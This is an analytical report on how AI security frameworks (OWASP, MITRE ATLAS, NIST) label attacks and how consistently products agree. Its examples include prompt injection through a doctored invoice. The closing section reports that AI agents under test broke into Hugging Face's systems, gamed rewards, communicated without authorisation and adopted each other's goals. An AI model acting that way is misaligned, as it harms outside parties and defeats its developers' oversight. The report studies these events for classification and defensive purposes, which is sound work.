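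The other founding participants were NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance, the Center for Internet Security, the Coalition for Secure AI and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. The Center for Internet Security's later statement, *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026), lists the AI Exchange and the GenAI Security Project as separate members.

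In the announcement, Rob van der Veer, who founded the AI Exchange, describes the aim as connecting existing frameworks instead of building another. The first steps include sharing plans and agreeing on definitions of safety, security and risk. To support its claim that conflicting guidance causes incidents, the announcement cites a SANS survey in which 60 percent of organizations reported that their teams lacked the skills they needed, and 27 percent reported breaches linked to those gaps. These figures measure a skills shortage, so they don't show how much harm conflicting definitions do.

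Members keep full independence, according to MOSAIC's website. This probably made them easier to recruit, but it also means none has to change a definition to match another's. Some members have their own vocabularies to protect. For example, the Coalition for Secure AI (2025) had already presented its Risk Map, based on data donated by Google, as "a common language".

MOSAIC's most concrete product is a shared taxonomy on OpenCRE, an open platform that links security standards. The AI Exchange introduced the taxonomy when MOSAIC formed, and a beta version was already online in April. It connects terms, controls and concepts across the participating standards. Each framework needs only one set of links to a shared reference like this, but translating between two frameworks through it means following two links in a row. If OpenCRE linked both direct and indirect injection to a general entry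 for prompt injection, a program following those links could confuse the two. The announcement doesn't specify whether the links record a type of relation.

Progress since then is harder to see. In *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP*, van der Veer (2026) told OWASP's board on 7 May that the group would work in a GitHub repository under OWASP's name. MOSAIC's *News & announcements* lists a standardised map of the participating initiatives among the next steps. The repository, OWASP's *MOSAIC*, had no published releases on 9 June, seven weeks after the founding meeting. It had a website and a discussion forum, so members may have made progress that didn't appear as releases.

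The GenAI Security Project's crosswalk is the largest set of links that a MOSAIC member has since published, but its page mentions neither MOSAIC nor OpenCRE. Two OWASP projects therefore offer separate ways to move between frameworks. If their links for prompt injection differ, users have no rule for choosing between them. Both projects belong to MOSAIC, which exists partly to reduce duplicate work, so this would be a good first problem for it to solve.

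MITRE was not a founding participant in MOSAIC and does not appear to have joined since. Others can still link to ATLAS, as the GenAI Security Project has done, because its data is public. But MITRE's staff know which techniques they are about to split or rename, and without them MOSAIC's participants will probably learn of each change only when the monthly edition comes out.

### Three definitions of prompt injection

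NIST takes part in MOSAIC, but its own taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is a set of definitions, not a crosswalk. It doesn't rank risks, as OWASP does, or collect case studies, as MITRE does. The 2025 edition, NIST AI 100-2e2025, arranges attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge (NIST, 2025). Under this scheme, the travel agency's invoice would count as an attack on a generative system in use, by someone who can supply a document but can't change the model.

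Codes such as NISTAML.015 come from an index that NIST added in the 2025 edition of its report. In slides about that edition, co-author Vassilev says the index lets people refer to individual attacks and helps companies build products that check compliance. Before that, vendors could cite NIST's terms but had no codes to attach to a finding.

SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* reports that NIST also renamed one class of attack from Abuse to Misuse. Misuse covers attempts to bypass a model's restrictions and produce harmful output, including jailbreaks. This groups attacks by the attacker's goal, while OWASP and ATLAS group them more by how they work, so the three vocabularies divide the same attacks differently.

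NIST defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits the mixing of untrusted text with a prompt from a more trusted source, such as the application's developer. It defines a jailbreak as a direct attack that tries to get past restrictions on what the model may produce. An attack can be both, but jailbreaking a model that has no developer's prompt isn't prompt injection, because there is no trusted text for the attacker's text to mix with.

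ATLAS defines prompt injection as input that makes a model act in unintended ways. That definition covers most jailbreaks, but ATLAS also lists jailbreaks as a separate technique. OWASP puts both in one category. The labels in this table are inferred from those definitions.

| Attack | NIST, 2025 edition | ATLAS 2026.07 | OWASP LLM list, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user persuades a bare model to write hate speech | Jailbreak | AML.T0054, possibly also AML.T0051.000 | LLM01 |
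| A customer tells the travel assistant to ignore its instructions and offer a free flight | Direct prompt injection | AML.T0051.000 | LLM01 |
| A doctored invoice makes the assistant send out the passenger list | Indirect prompt injection | AML.T0051.001 | LLM01 |
| Someone retrains a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests | Misuse | AML.T0018, Manipulate AI Model | LLM05 |

The differences can change a total considerably. Suppose a red team carries out 30 successful attacks by typing prompts. In 18 of them, a bare model produces forbidden content, and in the other 12 an application disobeys its developer. All 30 count as prompt injections under OWASP's categories, but only the last 12 do under NIST's definition. Under ATLAS the count could be anywhere from 12 to 30, because a tester may file each of the 18 under prompt injection, jailbreak or both. All three reports could be accurate,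 but a manager who compared them would think one system was more than twice as easy to attack as another.

Huwyler lists prompt injection and jailbreaking as separate types of misuse. NIST's request for information on agents uses the term "agent hijacking", which is close to Agent Goal Hijack in OWASP's agentic list. It also cites the 2025 taxonomy as a related resource.

A crosswalk can record these disagreements but can't resolve them. Testers can make translation between frameworks much easier by recording who supplied the text, whose instructions it overrode and what the model did next. An analyst can then choose the right label in each framework without relying on whether the original report said "jailbreak" or "injection".

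### NIST's draft of November 2026

NIST published a draft of the next edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), on 9 November 2026. Hamin wrote it with Vassilev and three others, and NIST is accepting comments until 18 December. The document has moved to a different series, so its number has changed from NIST AI 100-2 to SP 2400-102. A program that searches for new editions under the old number will not find it.

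The draft's summary describes the same hierarchy as the 2025 edition in almost the same words, but it uses "SI systems", short for super intelligence, instead of "AI systems". According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, an executive order directs US agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents.

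The new term is easy to misread, because researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. The draft still covers machine learning in general, and its keywords include "chatbot". A crosswalk should therefore treat NIST's "SI system" as equivalent to its earlier "AI system". Otherwise, a reader might conclude that the definitions no longer apply to the travel agency's assistant.

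The change has already produced mismatched names elsewhere. ExecutiveGov places Task Group 8, which works on agents, in the "NIST SI Consortium", while MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* places it in the "NIST AI Consortium". The draft also applies an older name change inconsistently, since its keywords still include "abuse", which NIST replaced with "misuse" in 2025.

Vendors should keep citing the 2025 edition for NIST codes until the new one is final, and mark any label taken from the draft as a draft label. Even a final edition can change slightly. NIST's page for the 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), lists a corrected file in April 2025 and another error in June. The April corrections to authors' affiliations and figure descriptions don't affect labels, but a later correction could.

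Commenters on the draft could ask NIST to publish a mapping from the 2025 codes to the new ones, with a relation for each pair. NIST already has a method for this, since Scarfone and colleagues recommend the five set relations for comparing a new version of a standard with the old one. With that mapping, vendors could automatically convert codes marked "equal" and send the rest to an analyst.

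## Whether different products give the same threat the same label

If two products label the same attack differently, even a perfect crosswalk carries the disagreement into every other framework, because it can only translate the label it is given. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) measures how often this happens in conventional security software, where ATT&CK labels have been common for years.

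### How three products labelled 37 threats

The study compared Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, three commercial products that monitor an organisation's computers for signs of attack. They rely on detection rules, which are search queries for activity such as a command that erases a computer's logs. Analysts usually label each rule with ATT&CK techniques by hand. The study used 2,251 labelled rules from October 2022.

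To find rules written for the same threat, Virkud and colleagues compiled a list of 3,920 names of hacking groups, malicious programs and campaigns, and searched the rules' descriptions for them. They used a keyword program to find threats that weren't on the list. They checked the results by hand and ended up with 191 threats. Nine appeared in the rules of all three products, and 37 in the rules of at least two.

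The products' technique labels matched completely for only one of the 37 threats. For 19 threats, no two products had any technique in common. Across all 37 threats, 37 of 296 technique labels matched between products, or 12.5 percent. For the nine threats that all three products named, 4 of 141 labels matched across all three, or 2.8 percent.

Some of this difference is legitimate, because a hacking group does many things and each product may look for different ones. For the group FIN7, Splunk's rules had nine techniques, Elastic's had three and Carbon Black's had two, with none in common. The three products could have shared at most two techniques, because Carbon Black's rules had only two. The percentages therefore exaggerate how often products label the same action differently.

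Other choices in the study made agreement easier. It used only rules that named the threat, so the rules clearly had the same target. It also ignored sub-techniques, so the products' labels didn't have to match in fine detail.

The clearest evidence comes from rules that detect nearly the same behaviour:

| Behaviour | Carbon Black | Elastic | Splunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using CVE-2021-4034 to gain higher privileges on a computer | T1548, Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism | T1068, Exploitation for Privilege Escalation; T1574, Hijack Execution Flow | T1068 |
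| A command associated with the attack tool Meterpreter | T1134, Access Token Manipulation | T1134 | T1059, Command and Scripting Interpreter; T1543, Create or Modify System Process |
| Running the network utility nslookup with certain options | Not compared | T1071, Application Layer Protocol | T1048, Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol |

A single Meterpreter command would trigger all three rules in the second row. All the labels are reasonable, since the command misuses the command line to take over another user's access. The last row is more troubling because the two techniques belong to different tactics. An investigator using Elastic would conclude that the attacker was trying to control the computer, while one using Splunk would suspect data theft.

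Labels were also inconsistent within products. Splunk had two similar rules for CVE-2021-34527, one labelled T1547 and the other T1218. The study describes such cases but doesn't count them, so it doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from labelling the same behaviour differently.

### What carries over to AI products

The causes of this disagreement also exist in AI security. Virkud and colleagues found MITRE's descriptions of T1548 and T1068 difficult to tell apart. ATLAS's descriptions of direct prompt injection and jailbreaking are similarly hard to distinguish. Frameworks also describe general methods, whereas a detection rule matches a particular command and an AI scanner sends a particular prompt, so somebody has to decide which method each command or prompt belongs to.

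The percentages may be very different for AI findings. The edition of ATT&CK in the study had 191 techniques, while each OWASP list has ten categories, so two products will agree more often on OWASP codes even with careless labeling. ATLAS has many more entries than an OWASP list, and two products may be using different monthly editions of it.

Researchers would also need another way to match findings. Few attacks on AI systems have a widely used name like FIN7 or EchoLeak, so searching descriptions for names would find little. Running the same attacks against every product and recording the label each product assigns would work better.

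### When people score the same flaw twice

CVSS offers far fewer choices than ATT&CK, with two to four options for each of its eight inputs. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) tested whether this is enough to make people agree in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*. They recruited 196 CVSS users with an average of 6.5 years' experience of it and asked each to score four flaws. The analysis focused on attack vector, user interaction and scope, three inputs that experts had described as troublesome.

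Scope, one of the two inputs on which Microsoft and NVD differed over EchoLeak, produced almost no agreement. For each of the five flaws tested, about 60 percent of participants chose "unchanged" and 40 percent chose "changed". The study measured agreement with Finn's coefficient:

Finn's coefficient = 1 − (variance of the answers / variance expected from random answers).

A value of 1 means that everyone gave the same answer, and 0 means that the answers varied as much as random ones. With two options coded as 0 and 1, random answers have a variance of 0.25, so a 60–40 split gives

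1 − (0.6 × 0.4) / 0.25 = 0.04.

The study's values for scope ranged from 0.04 to 0.08, which means that two participants picked at random would agree about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if they tossed coins. It is therefore hardly surprising that Microsoft and NVD disagree about scope.

CVSS's official examples count visiting a web page as user interaction when an attacker has planted code there that runs on every visit, but only 58 percent of participants did. By the reasoning in those examples, the employee's question to Copilot should probably have counted as interaction in EchoLeak's scores.

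Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to how often participants chose the correct value. Those who consulted the documentation while scoring did better, but about 30 percent of participants had never read it.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of their original flaws again, and 68 percent of them changed at least one severity rating:

| Flaw | People who scored it again | People who changed its severity |
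|---|---|---|
| Malicious code stored in a web page | 32 | 13 (41%) |
| Flaw in Adobe Acrobat | 27 | 12 (44%) |
| Server reveals its software version | 32 | 11 (34%) |
| Missing protection for a browser cookie | 27 | 15 (56%) |
| **Total** | **118** | **51 (43%)** |

The 68 percent is higher than the 43 percent because each person had two chances to change a rating. If each repeated rating independently has a 43 percent chance of changing, the share of people who change at least one is 1 − 0.57² = 0.68, which matches the result.

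Each of the last two flaws in the table is a missing precaution, which some participants thought CVSS shouldn't score at all. These two flaws don't explain the inconsistency, because participants changed about as many ratings for them (26 of 59) as for the other two (25 of 59). Some of the changes may have been small, because a minor adjustment can move a score to a different severity level if it is near the boundary.

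An analyst who would label the same finding differently next year can't be expected to match the label from another company's product. Any study of AI labels should therefore have each person label some findings twice, to separate disagreements between people from each person's own variation.

Software that uses a language model to choose labels also needs a check that it gives the same finding the same label each time. A fixed lookup table would pass this check because it always gives the same answer, but its labels could still differ from those of every other product.

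### Measuring agreement on AI labels

Finn's coefficient is a poor choice for AI labels because it assumes that the options fall in order along a scale, and OWASP's categories don't. In the CVSS study, a roughly 60–30 split between "network" and "adjacent" for one flaw's attack vector gave a coefficient of 0.75. A 70–30 split between "network" and "local" for another gave only 0.33, because those options are further apart on the scale.

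The simplest alternative is the share of findings that receive the same label, but this can look impressive when one category dominates. Suppose two products each label 80 of 100 findings LLM01 and the other 20 LLM02, and they agree on 70. If each had distributed its labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 68, because

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance the products achieved:

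κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.06.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. When one category accounts for most findings, as prompt injection may in red-team reports, two products can agree on 70 percent of labels and still have a kappa near 0. A useful report would include both percent agreement and kappa, along with a table of which labels the products confused, because the remedy depends on whether the confusion is between two similar categories or spread over all ten.

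Agreement has to be measured differently when a finding has several correct labels. If one product labels the doctored invoice LLM01 and LLM02 and another labels it only LLM01, they partly agree. Researchers can divide the number of labels the products share by the number of different labels they used, which gives one half in this case. They should also give every product the same instruction, either to list all applicable labels or to list only the main one, since mixing the two would produce disagreement unrelated to how the products classify the threat.

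MIT's AI Incident Tracker has compared language models' labels with people's, but the labels were categories of risk and harm, not ATLAS or OWASP codes. High agreement on those categories wouldn't show that two security products can distinguish a direct injection from a jailbreak. OWASP's account of its incident classifiers includes no agreement figure, and Cisco's statement about its hardest cases is only a guess.

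### Why "ten out of ten" says little

Virkud and colleagues found 19 security vendors that used ATT&CK in their advertising, and they cite a 2020 survey in which 57 percent of security professionals used ATT&CK to judge how well their products worked. A company that assesses cyber risk told them that its customers often interpreted 90 percent coverage as "90% secure".

A coverage claim usually omits the number of tests behind it. Imagine two AI security products that each claim to cover all ten OWASP risks:

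| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in each category | 1 | 1,000 |
| Attacks blocked | 10 of 10 | 10,000 of 10,000 |
| Coverage claim | 10 out of 10 | 10 out of 10 |
| Highest plausible failure rate in any one category | 95% | 0.3% |

The last row follows from a short calculation. A product that misses a share *f* of attacks will pass *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest plausible failure rate is the one at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

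*f* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

A product that misses 95 attacks in 100 can therefore still pass a single test. A thousand tests are much stronger evidence, as long as they aren't all versions of the same prompt.

More testing can make the claim less informative if a vendor counts a category as covered after detecting any attack in it. A product that catches one attack in a hundred, tested with a thousand attacks per category, will almost certainly detect at least one in every category, so it would score ten out of ten while missing 99 percent of attacks.

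ATT&CK coverage totals count each technique once, however many rules a product has for it. Carbon Black had 142 rules for T1218, in which attackers run malicious code through trusted system programs, while between 10 and 13 percent of techniques had only one rule.

The three products covered between 48 and 55 percent of ATT&CK's techniques. With only the rules that the vendors rated as high risk, Splunk's coverage fell from 52 to 25 percent and Elastic's from 48 to 26. Low-risk rules can still be useful, but analysts are less likely to look at their alerts.

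Full coverage may not be desirable, because adding a rule for every technique could make a product worse. Fifty-three of the 191 techniques had no rule in any of the three products. The researchers judged that 21 of these had no effective method of detection, often because a rule would produce too many false alarms, and that 13 targeted systems the products don't monitor, such as cloud servers.

Even an accurate coverage figure can't show that two products detect the same threats. A Splunk customer who switches to Elastic and looks for T1048 coverage might find a rule with that label but miss the nslookup rule, which Elastic files under T1071. Virkud and colleagues conclude that ATT&CK is useful for explaining alerts but a poor measure of how well a product detects attacks.

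### What a comparable test has to specify

SecureIQLab's March 2026 test plan is more informative than a coverage claim because it specifies the test conditions. It lists 18 AI security products for possible inclusion and describes 32 scenarios, of which 24 are attacks and eight are harmless requests that resemble attacks. Each product starts with its vendor's recommended default settings, and testers repeat every case.

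The harmless requests are essential because, without them, a product that blocked everything could get the highest score. It would stop all 24 attacks, but it would also block a training document about prompt injection or a 16-digit number that isn't a payment card.

The plan also distinguishes stopping an attack from recording it:

| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Blocks the attack and logs it | 100% |
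| Blocks the attack without a useful log | 75% |
| Logs the attack without blocking it | 25% |
| Does neither | 0% |

Vendors have two weeks to dispute their results, and any correction to the scoring applies to every product. SecureIQLab funds the test itself, though vendors can later pay to use the results in their marketing. SecureIQLab planned to publish the results on 20 July 2026.

The plan omits some information needed to compare the scores. It includes "multiple iterations" of each test without saying how many, and weighted scores without the weights. Excessive Agency has one scenario, while prompt injection has several, so if the final report gave only an average for each category, readers wouldn't know how much evidence was behind it.

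The labels in the plan's mapping table are also unreliable. The plan adopts OWASP's 2025 edition, but the table labels two tests with codes from the 2023 edition and omits the year. It uses "LLM03: Training Data Poisoning" for a test that puts toxic content in a database, and "LLM04: Model Denial of Service" for a flood of requests. A reader who looked up LLM03 in the 2025 edition would think the plan tested supply-chain attacks, although none of the 32 scenario descriptions mentions a compromised model or component.

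The two tests of excessive use have codes from different editions, even though they appear in the same table. An oversized prompt has the code LLM10:2025, while a flood of requests has the old code LLM04, but both belong under Unbounded Consumption in the 2025 edition. The table also lists ATLAS techniques without their codes or edition. SecureIQLab calls the table a "Rosetta Stone" for AI security, but users would have to correct it before using it that way.

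The security score doesn't depend on which label a product assigns. A product that blocks an injection but logs it as a data leak can still receive 100 percent. A separate operations score depends on whether alerts identify specific threats, but not on whether different products identify the same threat.

The testers will already have run the same attacks against many products, so they could easily publish the label each product gave to each attack, along with the label's edition. Researchers could then measure agreement between AI security products without having to match findings by name, which is how the ATT&CK study matched them.

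### Insurance decisions based on categories

Insurers have begun to cite OWASP's and MITRE's lists as evidence when deciding whom to insure and on what terms, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The study compares 55 AI threats, drawn largely from those lists, with 26 insurance products and exclusions, which gives 1,430 combinations. Three people independently coded each combination based on insurers' public statements, then settled disagreements by discussion. The published statistics measure how far the three agreed about insurers' positions, not whether people would choose the same OWASP or MITRE ATLAS label for a finding.

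The coders found that insurers claimed to cover the threat in 243 combinations and excluded it in 91. Another 127 were ambiguous, and in the remaining 969 the insurer had no clear public position or the product had nothing to do with the threat. These figures are based on insurers' public statements and don't measure what insurers would pay after a loss.

The makers of eight products claim to cover sensitive information disclosure, but none claims to cover Willison's lethal trifecta. The travel agency's leaked passenger list fits both descriptions. An adjuster would decide the insurance claim by the policy's wording and the facts, but an underwriter who relied on labels could judge the risk very differently depending on which label the agency's scanner used.

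The number of insurance products that cover a risk doesn't show how often it occurs. Leung and colleagues describe a companion paper that matched the 55 threats to 3,054 public incidents. Seven products claimed to cover model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as conditions change, but none of the incidents involved it. Only three products claimed to cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift may cause losses that companies never publicise, so the comparison doesn't prove that insurers have chosen badly.

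*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which proposes a way to price insurance for AI agents, checks its categories of loss against a public database of cyber incidents and finds that they cover most of the main types. The paper presents this as evidence that the categories are broad enough, not that they can predict how often agents will cause losses.

### Uses that can tolerate disagreement

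When Virkud and colleagues presented their results to MITRE, one staff member argued that inconsistent labels might not be a problem and could even be a good thing. Two labels can draw attention to different aspects of an attack, as they do for the Meterpreter command. The researchers agree that experienced analysts are unlikely to be misled when they use labels to explain an alert, but they object to using the same labels as a score.

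Search can work well with imperfect labels because analysts can include several at once and easily ignore a few irrelevant results. For example, an analyst looking for attempts to gain higher privileges can search for both T1548 and T1068, and will find all three products' rules for CVE-2021-4034.

To route findings consistently, two products only need to agree on which team should receive each one. Suppose they assign ATLAS labels to the same 100 findings and agree on 60. If 30 of the 40 disagreements are between direct injection and jailbreaking, and one team handles both, the products still route 90 findings the same way. Changing the definitions to resolve those 30 disagreements would not change which team handles those findings.

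Other uses need closer agreement because nobody may read the evidence before acting on the label:

| Use | What can go wrong | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two products | A difference in labelling looks like a difference in detection | The same attacks and the same labelling rules |
| Following a trend | A change of scanner looks like a change in attacks | One labelling method, or a period in which both scanners label the same findings |
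| Setting a premium or a contract term | One party pays more because of a disputed category | Written rules and somebody to settle disputes |
| Closing duplicates automatically | A real flaw disappears from the queue | Matching evidence and location as well as labels |

Before replacing one tool with another, a company can have both label the same 100 findings to learn which of these uses its tools support. If the labels match on 60, the true agreement rate is probably between about 50 and 70 percent, which is precise enough to show that a chart combining the two tools' labels would be unreliable. The company can also count how many of the disagreements in the sample would send a finding to the wrong team.

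## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and other findings that fit no category

Products may also label the same finding differently because no category fits it well. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. ATLAS and ATT&CK describe what an adversary does, but these agents belonged to an AI developer, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

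### From "intrusion" to "misaligned"

The first public account, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure — July 2026* (2026), describes an "intrusion" that was "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". Hugging Face didn't yet know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models were responsible and called the event a "security incident".

By 26 August, OpenAI was also using the vocabulary of alignment, which concerns whether an AI system pursues the goals its developers intended. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned" with their assigned tasks, and the incident as a "warning shot". According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used the plainer term "hacking incident" in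 the title of its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

None of these terms is a framework label. The press article *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) comes closest, since "went rogue" is close to OWASP's category Rogue Agents.

MITRE doesn't appear to have published a case study of the intrusion. The October 2026 edition of ATT&CK contains 61 campaigns, two more than the April edition. New entries on attacks on US water utilities and the breach of Mexican government infrastructure appear to account for the increase. A case study could still appear in ATLAS, since MITRE releases new editions monthly and has made it easier for outsiders to propose case studies.

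### Labels for the agents' actions

Security companies classified the intrusion without waiting for MITRE. Deepwatch labelled the first stage AML.T0010, which it calls "ML Supply Chain Compromise". Secure Blink mapped the intrusion to ATT&CK and described the mapping as its own hypothesis, since neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had published one.

Technique labels suit this part of the incident well. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the operator's speed and autonomy were new, but not "the moves it makes". A defender at another company can therefore use the labels to check for the same moves, whoever makes them. The labels also don't depend on what is known about the attacker, so any that an analyst applied correctly on 16 July were still correct when OpenAI came forward on 21 July.

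The labels don't show how serious the intrusion was. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) matched real attackers' use of AI to ATT&CK. Their results led them to question whether the number of techniques an attacker uses is a good guide to risk.

Deepwatch also had to fill in a field for the attacker, and entered "Autonomous OpenAI Evaluation Agent" as the "Intrusion Set", a term threat analysts normally use for activity they attribute to one organised adversary. The entry identifies the source, but it is misleading because it puts OpenAI's test in the same category as criminal groups and spies, and treats many agents as one. Agents based on more than one model took part, and others refused, including one that saw what the group was doing and reasoned that it was "clearly unethical".

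Much of the difficulty disappears if analysts treat the incident as several findings, because each affected system has a different problem:

| Affected system | What went wrong | Best source of labels | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's systems | Outside agents gained access | ATT&CK | Hugging Face's security team |
| OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI's own agents exceeded their access | ATT&CK | OpenAI's security team |
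| The models under test | The agents ignored the limits of their task | OWASP's agentic list | OpenAI's alignment researchers |

For Hugging Face, the agents were effectively an adversary. Only the third finding can't be expressed in ATLAS or ATT&CK, because no adversary had attacked the models.

### Whether the agents were "rogue"

ASI10 (Rogue Agents) in OWASP's agentic list fits the third finding. OWASP associates it with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action" and gives the "Replit meltdown" as an example. This appears to be the database deletion that Cisco uses to illustrate its own category for agents that go wrong without outside instruction.

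Other entries fit less well. ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, usually involves an outsider who replaces the agent's goal. ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, is closer because OpenAI's agents influenced one another through messages they weren't supposed to exchange, but those messages were genuine, and OWASP's example involves spoofed ones.

Whether an analyst chooses ASI10 may depend on whose summary of it the analyst reads:

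- TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes "compromised or misaligned" agents that act maliciously while appearing legitimate.
- Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes "compromised or malicious" agents that act as insider threats.
- PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* includes reward hacking, in which an agent games the measure of its success instead of doing what its developers wanted.

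The third description fits the incident almost exactly, since OpenAI calls reward hacking a primary driver of it. The second fits badly, because no outsider had compromised the agents and there is little sign of malice. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). An analyst who relied on Palo Alto Networks' summary could reasonably omit ASI10.

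### Why the agents acted

Even a correct ASI10 label gives only a rough idea of the cause. OpenAI identifies four patterns of misaligned behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. Each needs a different fix. Rewarding a model for admitting that a task is impossible, for example, wouldn't teach it to distrust another agent's instructions.

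The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 make up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. This may point to a link between unsolved tasks and harmful behavior, but agents would naturally ask for help with tasks they were stuck on, whether or not they went on to do anything harmful.

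A later OpenAI experiment provides stronger evidence about the conditions. It measured how often a model compromised computer infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product, neither of which the test had used. When an attack did occur, a list of its techniques would be the same for both set-ups, so this difference has to go in the description.

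Outsiders can't easily check explanations of this kind, whereas a researcher needs only a good account of what happened to confirm an ATT&CK label. METR and its partner Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators of future incidents to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

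Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, wrote days before the disclosure that an agent which drifts out of alignment is "indistinguishable from an insider attack". Forrester cites the intrusion as a real example of this. The comparison is fair for someone who sees only the logs of the agent's actions, but not for someone investigating the causes, because a company can rerun a model under changed conditions, as OpenAI did, and can't do this with an employee.

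### Who answers for the intrusion

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. According to the article, the incident is likely to raise questions about liability and disclosure standards.

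OpenAI describes the agents' actions as ones "that no human directed", but this leaves open who is responsible for the attack. People at OpenAI chose to test the models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards, and the company wasn't running its monitors of the models' reasoning on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* focuses on the models' operators. But it also gives the models the highest rating on its own scale of autonomy, which could easily give the impression that OpenAI had little to do with the attack.

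Analysts shouldn't use a framework label to settle liability, which depends on law and on facts they may not have. But they can record in a finding who operated the agent, what that operator had authorised and who was able to stop it. A lawyer or an insurer would need these facts, and ATLAS and OWASP codes don't include them.

### Which team receives the finding

OpenAI had warnings before July. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent taking part in unauthorised communication. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team opened an incident, made repairs and let testing resume. The leaders handling the outage didn't know how significant the agents' communication was. The event was a security problem and they treated it as one, but the alignment problem continued.

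A better label might have brought in the alignment researchers sooner, but only if somebody had first recognised what the agents were doing. OpenAI has since changed the routing so that it doesn't rely on one category. Its monitors now alert both researchers and security engineers when a model does something misaligned or dangerous. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

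The opposite difficulty arises with harm that needs no attack. OWASP lists Misinformation as a security risk, although a model can give a wrong answer without anyone's help. Suppose the travel agency's assistant tells a customer that she doesn't need a visa, and the airline refuses to let her board. There are at least three possible causes, and the labels below are inferred from the categories' definitions:

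| Cause | OWASP LLM list, 2026 edition | ATLAS 2026.07 | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model invented the rule | LLM07, Misinformation | None | The team that runs the assistant |
| The agency's visa data was out of date | LLM07, arguably | None | Whoever maintains the data |
| An attacker altered the data that a lookup tool returns | LLM07; LLM05, Data and Model Poisoning | AML.T0099, AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | The security team |

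The customer's complaint is the same in all three cases. If the agency's ticket system accepts only ATLAS labels, the first two findings can't be entered. If it sends everything marked LLM07 to the security team, that team will spend much of its time on mistakes it can't fix. The agency could avoid both problems by sending the complaint to the assistant's team first, with the cause marked "unknown", and adding an attack label only if someone finds evidence of one.

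OWASP's choice is defensible because attackers can exploit the same weakness, for example by publishing malware under a package name that models tend to invent. But adding accidental errors to ATLAS would make it less useful to people who investigate attacks.

### Gaps that researchers have documented

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, argue that frameworks such as OWASP's list are based mainly on theory and miss problems that developers face every day. They collected about 2.2 million discussions from Hugging Face and linked GitHub projects, and trained a classifier to find those about security, which selected 312,868 (14 percent). They read a sample of 753 and sorted the problems into 32 types.

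The most frequent problems included incompatible software components and unsafe deserialization, which means loading a saved file in a way that can run code hidden inside it. Problems with models and data, such as harmful output and leaks of sensitive information, often had no concrete solution.

Some common problems already have labels. For example, CWE has long had an entry for unsafe deserialization, CWE-502. The larger gap is in labels for accidents, such as incompatible components, which may force a developer to keep an old version with a known flaw. ATLAS doesn't cover accidents, and OWASP's Supply Chain category is too broad to identify the problem.

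Only about 1 percent of the discussions in the study contained "security", "vulnerability", "CVE", "CWE" or a close variant. The 14 percent figure depends on the classifier, but a small check supports it. The researchers read 100 discussions without any of those words and judged 18 to be about security. Given the sample size, the true share among such discussions is probably between 12 and 27 percent. A company that searches its developers' messages for framework terms will therefore miss most of the security problems they describe.

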